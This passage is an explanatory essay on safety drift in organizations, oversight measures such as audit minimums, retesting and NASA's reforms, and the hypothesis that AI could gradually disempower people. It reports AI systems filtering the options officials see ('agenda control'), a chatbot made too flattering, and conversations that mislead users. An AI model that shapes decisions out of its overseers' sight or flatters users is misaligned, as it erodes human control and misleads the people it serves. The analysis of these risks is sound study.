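The power to stop work also does little about the pressure itself. In *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, Lyneis and Madnick (2009) compared ways of dealing with that pressure by simulating a generic organization over 36 months. In their model, following safety rules takes time, so when work piles up, people follow fewer rules and incidents become more frequent. Managers can respond by enforcing the rules, providing enough staff to follow them, or learning from incidents how to improve them.

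| What the organization does | Change in workload from month 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on staff to protect themselves | Permanent 5% increase | The incident rate settles at a higher level |
| Enforces rules when incidents increase | Permanent 5% increase | The incident rate returns almost to its starting level as capacity grows |
| Enforces rules when incidents increase | Random variation around the old average | Safety begins a slow decline at about month 20 |
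| Provides enough staff to follow every rule | Random variation | Incidents are fewer and steadier, but each person completes fewer tasks |
| Learns from incidents, without the extra staff | Random variation | The rules improve, but many of the gains are gone by month 36 |
| Learns from incidents, with the extra staff | Random variation | The incident rate is the lowest of all |

Enforcing the rules worked when the workload rose permanently but not when it varied randomly, even though the average workload hadn't risen in the second case. A permanent increase makes it clear that the organization needs more people. When the workload varies randomly, staff get through each busy spell by cutting corners, and managers then plan capacity around the shorter time the work now takes. The next busy spell therefore starts with fewer staff hours, which makes the rules harder to follow.

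The same could happen in the claims office. At three minutes each, reviewing 1,000 decisions properly takes 50 hours. If reviewers rush during a busy winter and average two minutes, next year's budget may cover only 33 hours. Enforcing the three-minute standard would then be pointless because reviewers wouldn't have time to meet it. To avoid this, the manager has to base staffing on the time a proper review takes, not the recent average.

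The simulation is weaker evidence for the benefits of extra staff than for the limits of enforcement. Lyneis and Madnick represented a high priority for safety as enough capacity to follow every rule, so we would expect people in the model to follow more of them. They also assumed that safety work adds nothing to output, which may exaggerate how much that work reduces output. The failure of enforcement follows less obviously from the assumptions, and it has some support outside the model. Lyneis and Madnick cite research on a call centre where the time spent on each call fell over the years, along with the centre's standards and capacity.

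### A minimum audit rate and failures written in advance

Organizations tend to check less after things go well, so one remedy is to set a minimum review rate that stays in place however good the results are. Without a minimum, an office that halved its review rate after every quarter without problems could go from 20% to 1.25% in a year.

A simple formula can help to set the minimum. If reviewers choose outputs at random, then when a new kind of fault appears:

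average number of faulty outputs up to the first one found = 1 / (review rate × catch rate)

If reviewers check 20% of decisions and catch 80% of the faulty ones they check, the first faulty decision they catch will be about the sixth on average. At a review rate of 5% it will be the 25th, and at 1.25% the 100th. These averages don't depend on how common the fault is, so managers can choose a rate before they know what will go wrong. They only have to decide how many faulty decisions they could still put right. They should also leave a margin, because at a 5% review rate there is about a one in twenty chance that more than 73 faulty decisions will pass before reviewers catch one.

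Checking 50 of 1,000 daily decisions would cost $150 a day at the $3 per review assumed for the insurers Northern and Coastal. The minimum has to apply separately to each important type of decision, because a sample of mostly small claims may contain very few large ones. It also has to be a percentage, because a fixed number of reviews covers a shrinking share of the work as output grows.

Managers can meet such a minimum even as the reviews become superficial. Halving the catch rate has the same effect in the formula as halving the review rate, so an audit minimum also needs seeded errors to measure the catch rate.

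Organizations can look for faults before deployment as well as auditing for them afterward. In a pre-mortem, people assume that the project has failed and write down how. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers describe a plausible chain of decisions that could lead to a failure, to make explicit the risks they are silently accepting. In the claims office, one such chain might begin with the manager cutting review after six good months. The supplier then replaces the model, the technical team is too busy to test it on time, and customers with valid claims accept refusals that nobody in the office has read.

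A pre-mortem might take an afternoon, but it is of little use unless each step leads to a rule or a measurement. For example, the office could make it a rule to return to full review whenever it adopts a new model. Pre-mortems can also become routine, with teams copying last year's scenario. A few specific scenarios may work better than a complete list, which could weaken the warning, as NASA's overuse of its "catastrophe" category did.

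### Raw records, written answers and a second summary

Access to the original records lets directors see what people left out at each layer of reporting, but only if they use it. A director could choose one reassuring sentence in each board paper and ask to see the evidence behind it, back to the log. In the earlier example, this would have led the director from the "low and stable" error rate to the reviewer's estimate of 31 wrong refusals a week. Reading ten random claims would probably have missed the fault, because it affected fewer than 1% of decisions.

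Giving directors access to records reduces privacy, since claims files contain medical and financial details. People may also write differently if they expect directors to read their comments. An organization might therefore give directors access only to records about the work and keep those records out of staff appraisals.

A second summary helps most if its writer starts from the raw log. In the earlier calculation, adding a second line with four layers gave the directors a 65% chance of seeing a caveat. If the second line were instead a single summary written from the log, with an 80% chance of keeping the caveat, their chance would be 88%. This assumes that the summary doesn't share blind spots with the existing reports, so a person or a different AI model should write it. Over time, the writers may start comparing drafts to avoid embarrassing disagreements, and the directors would then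 lose the benefit without knowing it.

Managers sometimes receive a warning and reject it. Barkett and colleagues propose that organizations formally record safety objections, answer them in writing and let people take them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure. Recording an objection is not enough, as Boisjoly's 1985 memo shows. If managers had been required to reply, they would have had to explain why the joint was safe enough to fly while Thiokol looked for a solution, and someone outside Thiokol could have judged that explanation. This might not have changed the outcome, because the engineers sincerely believed their analysis, but it would have tested that analysis months before the teleconference, when there was more time to find new data.

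Written answers take up experts' time, and some objections will be trivial or repetitive. The practice fails when experts answer with stock phrases such as "known and accepted". In each reply, experts should say what evidence would change their minds. If a later event produces that evidence, the organization reopens the objection without the dissenter having to raise it again.

### Retesting, rollback and practice without the AI

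An office should retest its AI system after every announced update, and also at regular intervals because suppliers can change a model without telling anyone. If the system normally gets 2% of decisions wrong, the office needs about 480 test cases with reliable answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. An assessor who decides 20 claims a day from scratch would need 24 days to prepare them.

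Organizations usually cut back on retesting gradually, by exempting minor updates. These exemptions seem risky, since one of the changes that made the agent worse in the Claude Code episode was an added instruction to keep answers short.

If a test fails, the office can roll back to the previous version of the model, as OpenAI did after an update made ChatGPT too flattering. The office should rehearse this so that it can act quickly, because a rollback can't undo decisions that have already taken effect. Suppliers sometimes withdraw old versions, so the office should also find out how long the previous one will remain available.

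When no older version is available, people have to do the work. Drills can measure whether they can do it, and regular practice can maintain that ability. If eight assessors each spent one day a month deciding 20 claims without AI, they would handle 160 of the month's 22,000 or so claims, or 0.7%. Three months of practice would also produce 480 independently decided cases. These would be enough for the retest and would reduce the extra work it requires, provided that the assessors take a random selection of claims and don't see the AI's answers.

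Practice is most likely to fail if it includes only familiar problems. Barkett and colleagues describe the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and operators faced partly contradictory readings. Their training had covered expected faults, but not this combination. A claims office that practises only for a complete outage may be just as unprepared for an AI system that keeps running but gets half the claims of one type wrong.

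### What became of NASA's reforms after Columbia

NASA tried several of these measures long before AI agents existed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent authority over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them. Congress required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had advised NASA since 1968, to report every year on NASA's management, safety culture and compliance with the board's recommendations, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*.

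Both reforms lasted. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel submitted its *ASAP Annual Report for 2024* (2025) to Congress under a law passed in 2005, and it was still examining technical authority in its next report. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel wanted that authority to be independent of cost and schedule, consistent across programmes, adequately funded and supported by leaders.

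The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, in June 2024, tested how well the reforms worked. Starliner had thruster trouble on two earlier uncrewed flights. After the first, in 2019, reviewers identified both organizational and technical problems, and NASA reported that Boeing planned to strengthen its engineering board and its testing. On the crewed flight, five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the International Space Station, and the spacecraft temporarily could not fully control its movement. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked.

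According to SpaceQ (2026), an investigation team set up by NASA found that years of being close to launch had created stress and fatigue, and that nobody was sure who had authority over which decisions. The team also found that people saw leaders at NASA's commercial crew programme and at Boeing as too willing to accept risk and too quick to dismiss dissent. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (quoted in Central Florida Public Media, *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*, 2026).

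This sounds much like the findings on the shuttle accidents. Roberto, who studied how NASA's managers played down ambiguous threats before the loss of Columbia, thinks many of the same problems were at work (*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, 2026). NASA was also slow to acknowledge how serious the Starliner flight was, waiting until February 2026 to class it as a Type A mishap, its highest category. The threshold is $2 million in losses, which Isaacman said the flight had exceeded about a hundredfold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). He added that he wasn't comparing the flight with the shuttle disasters. Isaacman had taken office only two months earlier, so he could criticize these decisions without having made them, but investigators had finished their report before he arrived.

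In 2003, NASA managers refused requests for images of Columbia's damaged wing. In 2024, NASA and Boeing studied Starliner's thrusters at length, and NASA then judged the capsule unsafe for the crew and brought it back empty. That decision is the best evidence that NASA had improved, but it was easier than it would have been in 2003 because the astronauts could wait on the station and come home in a SpaceX capsule.

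The reforms seem to have weakened because NASA changed how it buys spacecraft. In 2014 it gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts and took a less active part in development than it had with the shuttle. The investigators said this hands-off approach limited what NASA knew about Starliner. For example, since early in its development the spacecraft had lacked the required backup for the engine burns that bring it out of orbit, but nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the crewed launch. The safety panel concluded that such contracts had made roles unclear and eroded technical oversight, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

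The contracts can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX had the same type of contract and has flown crews since 2020. But they show how an independent authority can keep its formal powers but lose the information it needs to use them. Rasmussen observed that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. An organization that buys its AI from a supplier is in a similar position if its safety staff can veto the system but can't see when the supplier changes it.

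Oversight is also vulnerable to losses of money and staff. The panel warned in its 2025 report that departures and an uncertain budget could harm NASA's oversight. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2026) describes two offers of deferred resignation in 2025 and a budget that pointed to further cuts. Cook and Rasmussen had predicted a cycle in which an organization becomes stricter after a publicized accident, then gradually loosens its limits again during a long quiet period. NASA's experience fits this cycle, but NASA is only one agency, and Starliner followed a change of contracts as well as a quiet period.

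### Outside scrutiny of AI developers

AI developers have adopted a few of the same measures, but the public record often contains only a company's description or its plans.

| Measure | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts | In operation, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI decides which alerts are severe |
| Outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach | Completed in August 2026 | It left out earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned fixes |
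| Anthropic's independent review with METR | Planned when the company announced it | Outsiders can't judge it before it produces results |
| Anonymous incident reporting across the industry | Proposed by Barkett and colleagues | Staff have to recognize an incident before they can report it |

Barkett and colleagues say outside evaluators should have access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, get their funding from elsewhere and publish their own findings. The investigators from METR and Redwood met only part of this standard because they depended on OpenAI for access.

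Evaluators who work inside a company for months could see much more, including how staff respond to minor warnings. They could also come to share the staff's idea of what is normal. The FAA, which let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX, had come to rely on decades of successful cooperation instead of checking. Changing the evaluators regularly would reduce this risk, but it would also repeatedly remove people who had learned how the company works.

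Barkett and colleagues recommend copying aviation's anonymous, no-fault system for incident reports, so that people can describe problems without risking punishment. They also admire the NTSB, which investigates independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. These schemes help mainly with problems that people notice but are afraid to report, and less with problems they have stopped noticing. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, partly because they couldn't have treated every one as a possible crisis. Lyneis and Madnick cite a similar finding about hospital nurses, who took satisfaction in solving problems quickly and so had less reason to raise the causes with their superiors. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary work can reveal problems that neither group would report.

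Governments could make audits and incident reports compulsory, but laws change more slowly than technology. Rasmussen noted in 1997 that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules. An AI supplier may replace a model within months, so a law that specified today's tests would soon be out of date. Rasmussen described an alternative in American workplace law, a general duty to keep workplaces free from "recognised hazards", which lets employers choose the method. Such a duty adapts more quickly, though critics feared it would be too loose to enforce. It is also weaker where deviance has become normal, because people may no longer recognize the hazard. A legal minimum for random audits, with the results sent to someone outside the company, would apply whether or not people recognized the hazard.

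## Whether drift explains a gradual loss of human influence

Rules that restore human review work only if someone with authority wants them and can still enforce them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose that ability across the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Its argument is about incentives, supported by historical examples but very little measurement.

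### An agency that delegates in three steps

Suppose a government agency receives 100,000 applications a year for disability support and employs 400 caseworkers. In year one, an AI system starts sorting the applications, but the caseworkers still decide them. In year four, the system takes over the decisions, and people hear only the appeals. In year seven, it takes over the appeals too, and three officials sign a list of results every Friday. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes people in this position as thoughtless "approvers". By then, the waiting time has fallen from five months to three weeks, and the minister is still legally responsible for every decision.

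People can lose influence even at the sorting stage. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organization RAND describes "agenda control", in which an AI system determines which options people see without making the decision itself. In the agency, the system might put applications it rates as weak at the back of the queue, and some applicants might give up before a caseworker opens their file.

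### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence may matter more. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and those people can refuse. After year four, a minister who wanted to cut disability awards by a third would need someone to change a setting, whereas before she would have needed 400 caseworkers to go along with the cut.

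The historical evidence for this premise is suggestive. States expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. "Rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income, tend to depend less on their citizens and be less accountable to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established laws and habits can also keep a state responsive. Nobody knows how long they would keep it responsive if it hardly needed its people, because no such state has existed.

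Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI reduces the need for people. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but AI might eventually replace human thinking in nearly all tasks. This premise is a forecast, since labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60% for over a century. If it came true, people would lose influence as customers as well as workers, because most of them buy things with their wages.

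The third premise is that competition rewards replacing people with AI. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and states face similar pressure from other states. Expecting to automate can be enough to start the process. Once the agency plans to automate appeals, it has little reason to train new caseworkers, and the resulting shortage later makes automation look necessary.

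Finally, losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Even a remedy can add to the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would rely on the state for money and it would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have little say in what happens, an outcome that would be easy to mistake for success. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

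### Where the argument resembles drift

The agency's history has the small, locally rational steps that Dekker describes. Nobody proposed to remove people from disability decisions. Long waits were hurting applicants, and each change made the waits shorter. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect the loss of human influence to come from people and institutions following their ordinary incentives.

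Competitive pressure also appears in both accounts, but it plays a larger role in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Rasmussen's pressures push an organization toward its limits, and a careful organization can resist them. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't, so caution becomes rare. This is more plausible for companies than for a public agency, since no rival can take away the agency's applicants. The pressure on the agency comes from its budget and from comparisons with faster agencies elsewhere.

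The appeals show why the feedback is weak. Suppose the agency refuses 40,000 applications a year and 4,000 people appeal. Human reviewers used to overturn 1,000 of those refusals, or 25%. The AI system that now hears the appeals relies on the same assumptions as the original decisions, so it overturns only 200, or 5%. The agency's managers see the overturn rate fall and conclude that first decisions have improved.

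Economic figures could mislead a country in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. A government that watched wages for signs of trouble would at first find them reassuring.

Dekker's point that protective bodies can drift along with the organizations they oversee also applies here. The appeals process was meant to correct the agency but changed along with it. Similarly, the regulator approved the longer maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines. Kulveit and colleagues expect courts, legislatures and oversight boards to adopt AI for the same reasons as the institutions they oversee, so that eventually a review of one AI system's decisions may rest on the work of another.

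### What drift leaves unexplained

Drift theory assumes a safety boundary, and usually an accident that reveals it, but a gradual loss of human influence may have neither. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. Payments could continue as usual even after the agency passes the point where anyone can take its decisions back.

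Some versions of the hypothesis include an accident. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI slowly weaken society until a chain of events makes it collapse. This resembles Turner's incubation period, and drift theory fits Kasirzadeh's scenario better than it fits the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

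An accident also harms the organization that caused it. Alaska Airlines lost an aircraft and everyone on board, and federal investigators examined its maintenance records. The agency, however, saves money when it wrongly refuses applicants. If each award is worth $8,000 a year, 800 fewer successful appeals save it $6.4 million in the first year. The refused applicants bear the loss, so any correction has to come from them, the courts or the voters, and the hypothesis is that all three are losing influence.

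The largest gap in drift theory is that it explains how people can fail to notice a series of steps, but not why they couldn't reverse them afterwards. NASA stopped flying and redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and an airline can shorten a greasing interval within days. For a loss of influence to last, people who notice it must be unable to do much about it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can happen because people whose work and taxes are no longer needed can't exert pressure by withholding them. Drift could help explain how the agency reached its condition in year seven, but explaining why it stays that way requires a theory of power.

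### Whether people could take the decisions back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that its writer calls very rough, makes the most detailed case against the hypothesis. One objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it better as it develops and to use AI to help solve it.

NASA's engineers watched the shuttle's O-ring damage for years and came to accept it, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI, by contrast, began withdrawing its flattering version of ChatGPT within days, but it still had the previous model and staff who knew how to restore it. An agency that dismissed its caseworkers years ago would have neither an old system nor people to run it. The objection is therefore strong for the early steps and weaker for the later ones. Data on how often institutions have taken back work after losing the staff who did it would help settle the matter.

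The essay also argues that people will keep legal control. If AI replaces workers, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax it. Officials will keep their formal powers. The more likely danger, on this view, is that a few people end up with most of the power. The writer guesses that a future in which everyone loses influence, even though AI systems do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

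In a reply published with the essay, a member of Kulveit's group argues that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government sets or spends them. Property also depends on a state willing to protect it. Another commenter objects that British kings didn't lose power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and overthrew another. The British example shows that legal titles can outlast real power, but it is poor evidence that people can lose power without noticing.

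The minister in charge of the agency can legally overturn any refusal, but she can't read 40,000 of them, and the system that made them also writes her briefings. Her legal control is real if she can get other advice and act on it. The critics' reply also offers limited comfort to everyone else. If a small group of owners and officials kept control, the applicants would be disempowered even though humanity as a whole would not be.

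### Whether AI or public resistance could restore influence

AI could also strengthen oversight. The essay suggests that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn of a coming loss of control in time to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues also see some promise in using AI for oversight, and propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. At the agency, a free AI assistant could help applicants write better appeals and triple the number of appeals to 12,000.

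There is some evidence that this could work, since Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But better appeals help only if whoever hears them can reach a different conclusion. If the agency's own system kept overturning 5% of appeals, the extra appeals would correct 400 more refusals and leave most of the faulty ones in place. Leaders also have to want the truth, and one reply to the essay points out that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers today.

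Jedlička argues that the hypothesis leaves out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and that they treat society as passive. Disruptive technology has provoked organized opposition before, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions.

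This is a good reason to doubt that the loss would be smooth or happen everywhere at once. If some countries kept human caseworkers, others could compare results and copy them. But strikes also illustrate the first premise, because they work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance may therefore be most effective early, before most people expect to need it. Jedlička notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he uses such cases to suggest possibilities rather than predict what will happen with AI.

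### What studies of users have found

The best data so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or make personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

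| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

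Actual harm is probably undercounted, because few people return to a chat to say they regret its advice. Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the rise. However, the people giving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, and personal conversations make up more of the sample. The study didn't follow the same users over time, so it can't show that anyone gradually handed over more of their judgement.

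Users were more likely than average to approve of the conversations with potential for harm. Their ratings were also above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Users evidently complained about the harm they noticed. Drift requires this kind of weak feedback, and a company that trained its models on such ratings could make the problem worse. In a test with artificial prompts, the scores from one Anthropic model used in training did little to encourage or discourage potentially harmful responses.

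These findings provide little evidence about institutions. Sharma and colleagues point out that relying on an adviser doesn't necessarily disempower anyone, and neither does losing the skill of navigating by the stars once GPS is available. They suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well, but they didn't test this. The closest organizational evidence is from the software company where about a third of code changes eventually went through without human review. Its managers could presumably have ordered more review, so the figures show delegation rather than a loss of control.

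### How to tell delegation from a lasting loss

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision it handles. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These could reveal a trend, but they mainly measure how much people have delegated. Ministers have always delegated nearly all individual decisions to caseworkers, and have kept control as long as the caseworkers' decisions changed when the rules did.

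A more direct test is what happens when people with legal authority order a change the agency would rather avoid. Suppose parliament tells the agency to accept a type of medical evidence it has been rejecting. Doing so will mean paying more claims. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions made by AI | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Time before a costly new rule changes decisions | 1 month | 2 months | 14 months |
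| Appeals a month that people could hear from scratch | 330 | 150 | 20 |
| Human rulings that the system follows in later cases | 98% | 90% | 40% |

AI makes the same share of first decisions in all three years, so that figure alone would show no change. In year four the delegation leaves human influence intact, because people can still change the results and take back the work. By year ten their orders have little effect. One slow year might only mean a badly managed software project. Repeated failures, despite enough money and a serious attempt, would be much stronger evidence. A series like this can show that a loss is becoming harder to reverse, though no observation can prove that it is permanent.

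The test works only if people ask for changes, and agenda control could stop them from asking. If AI drafts the minister's options, she may never learn that the agency could accept other evidence. The agency could check for this by having caseworkers and applicants' groups draft options for the same problem without AI. If ministers often chose options missing from the AI's list, the system would be limiting their decisions, even if they had never needed to override it.
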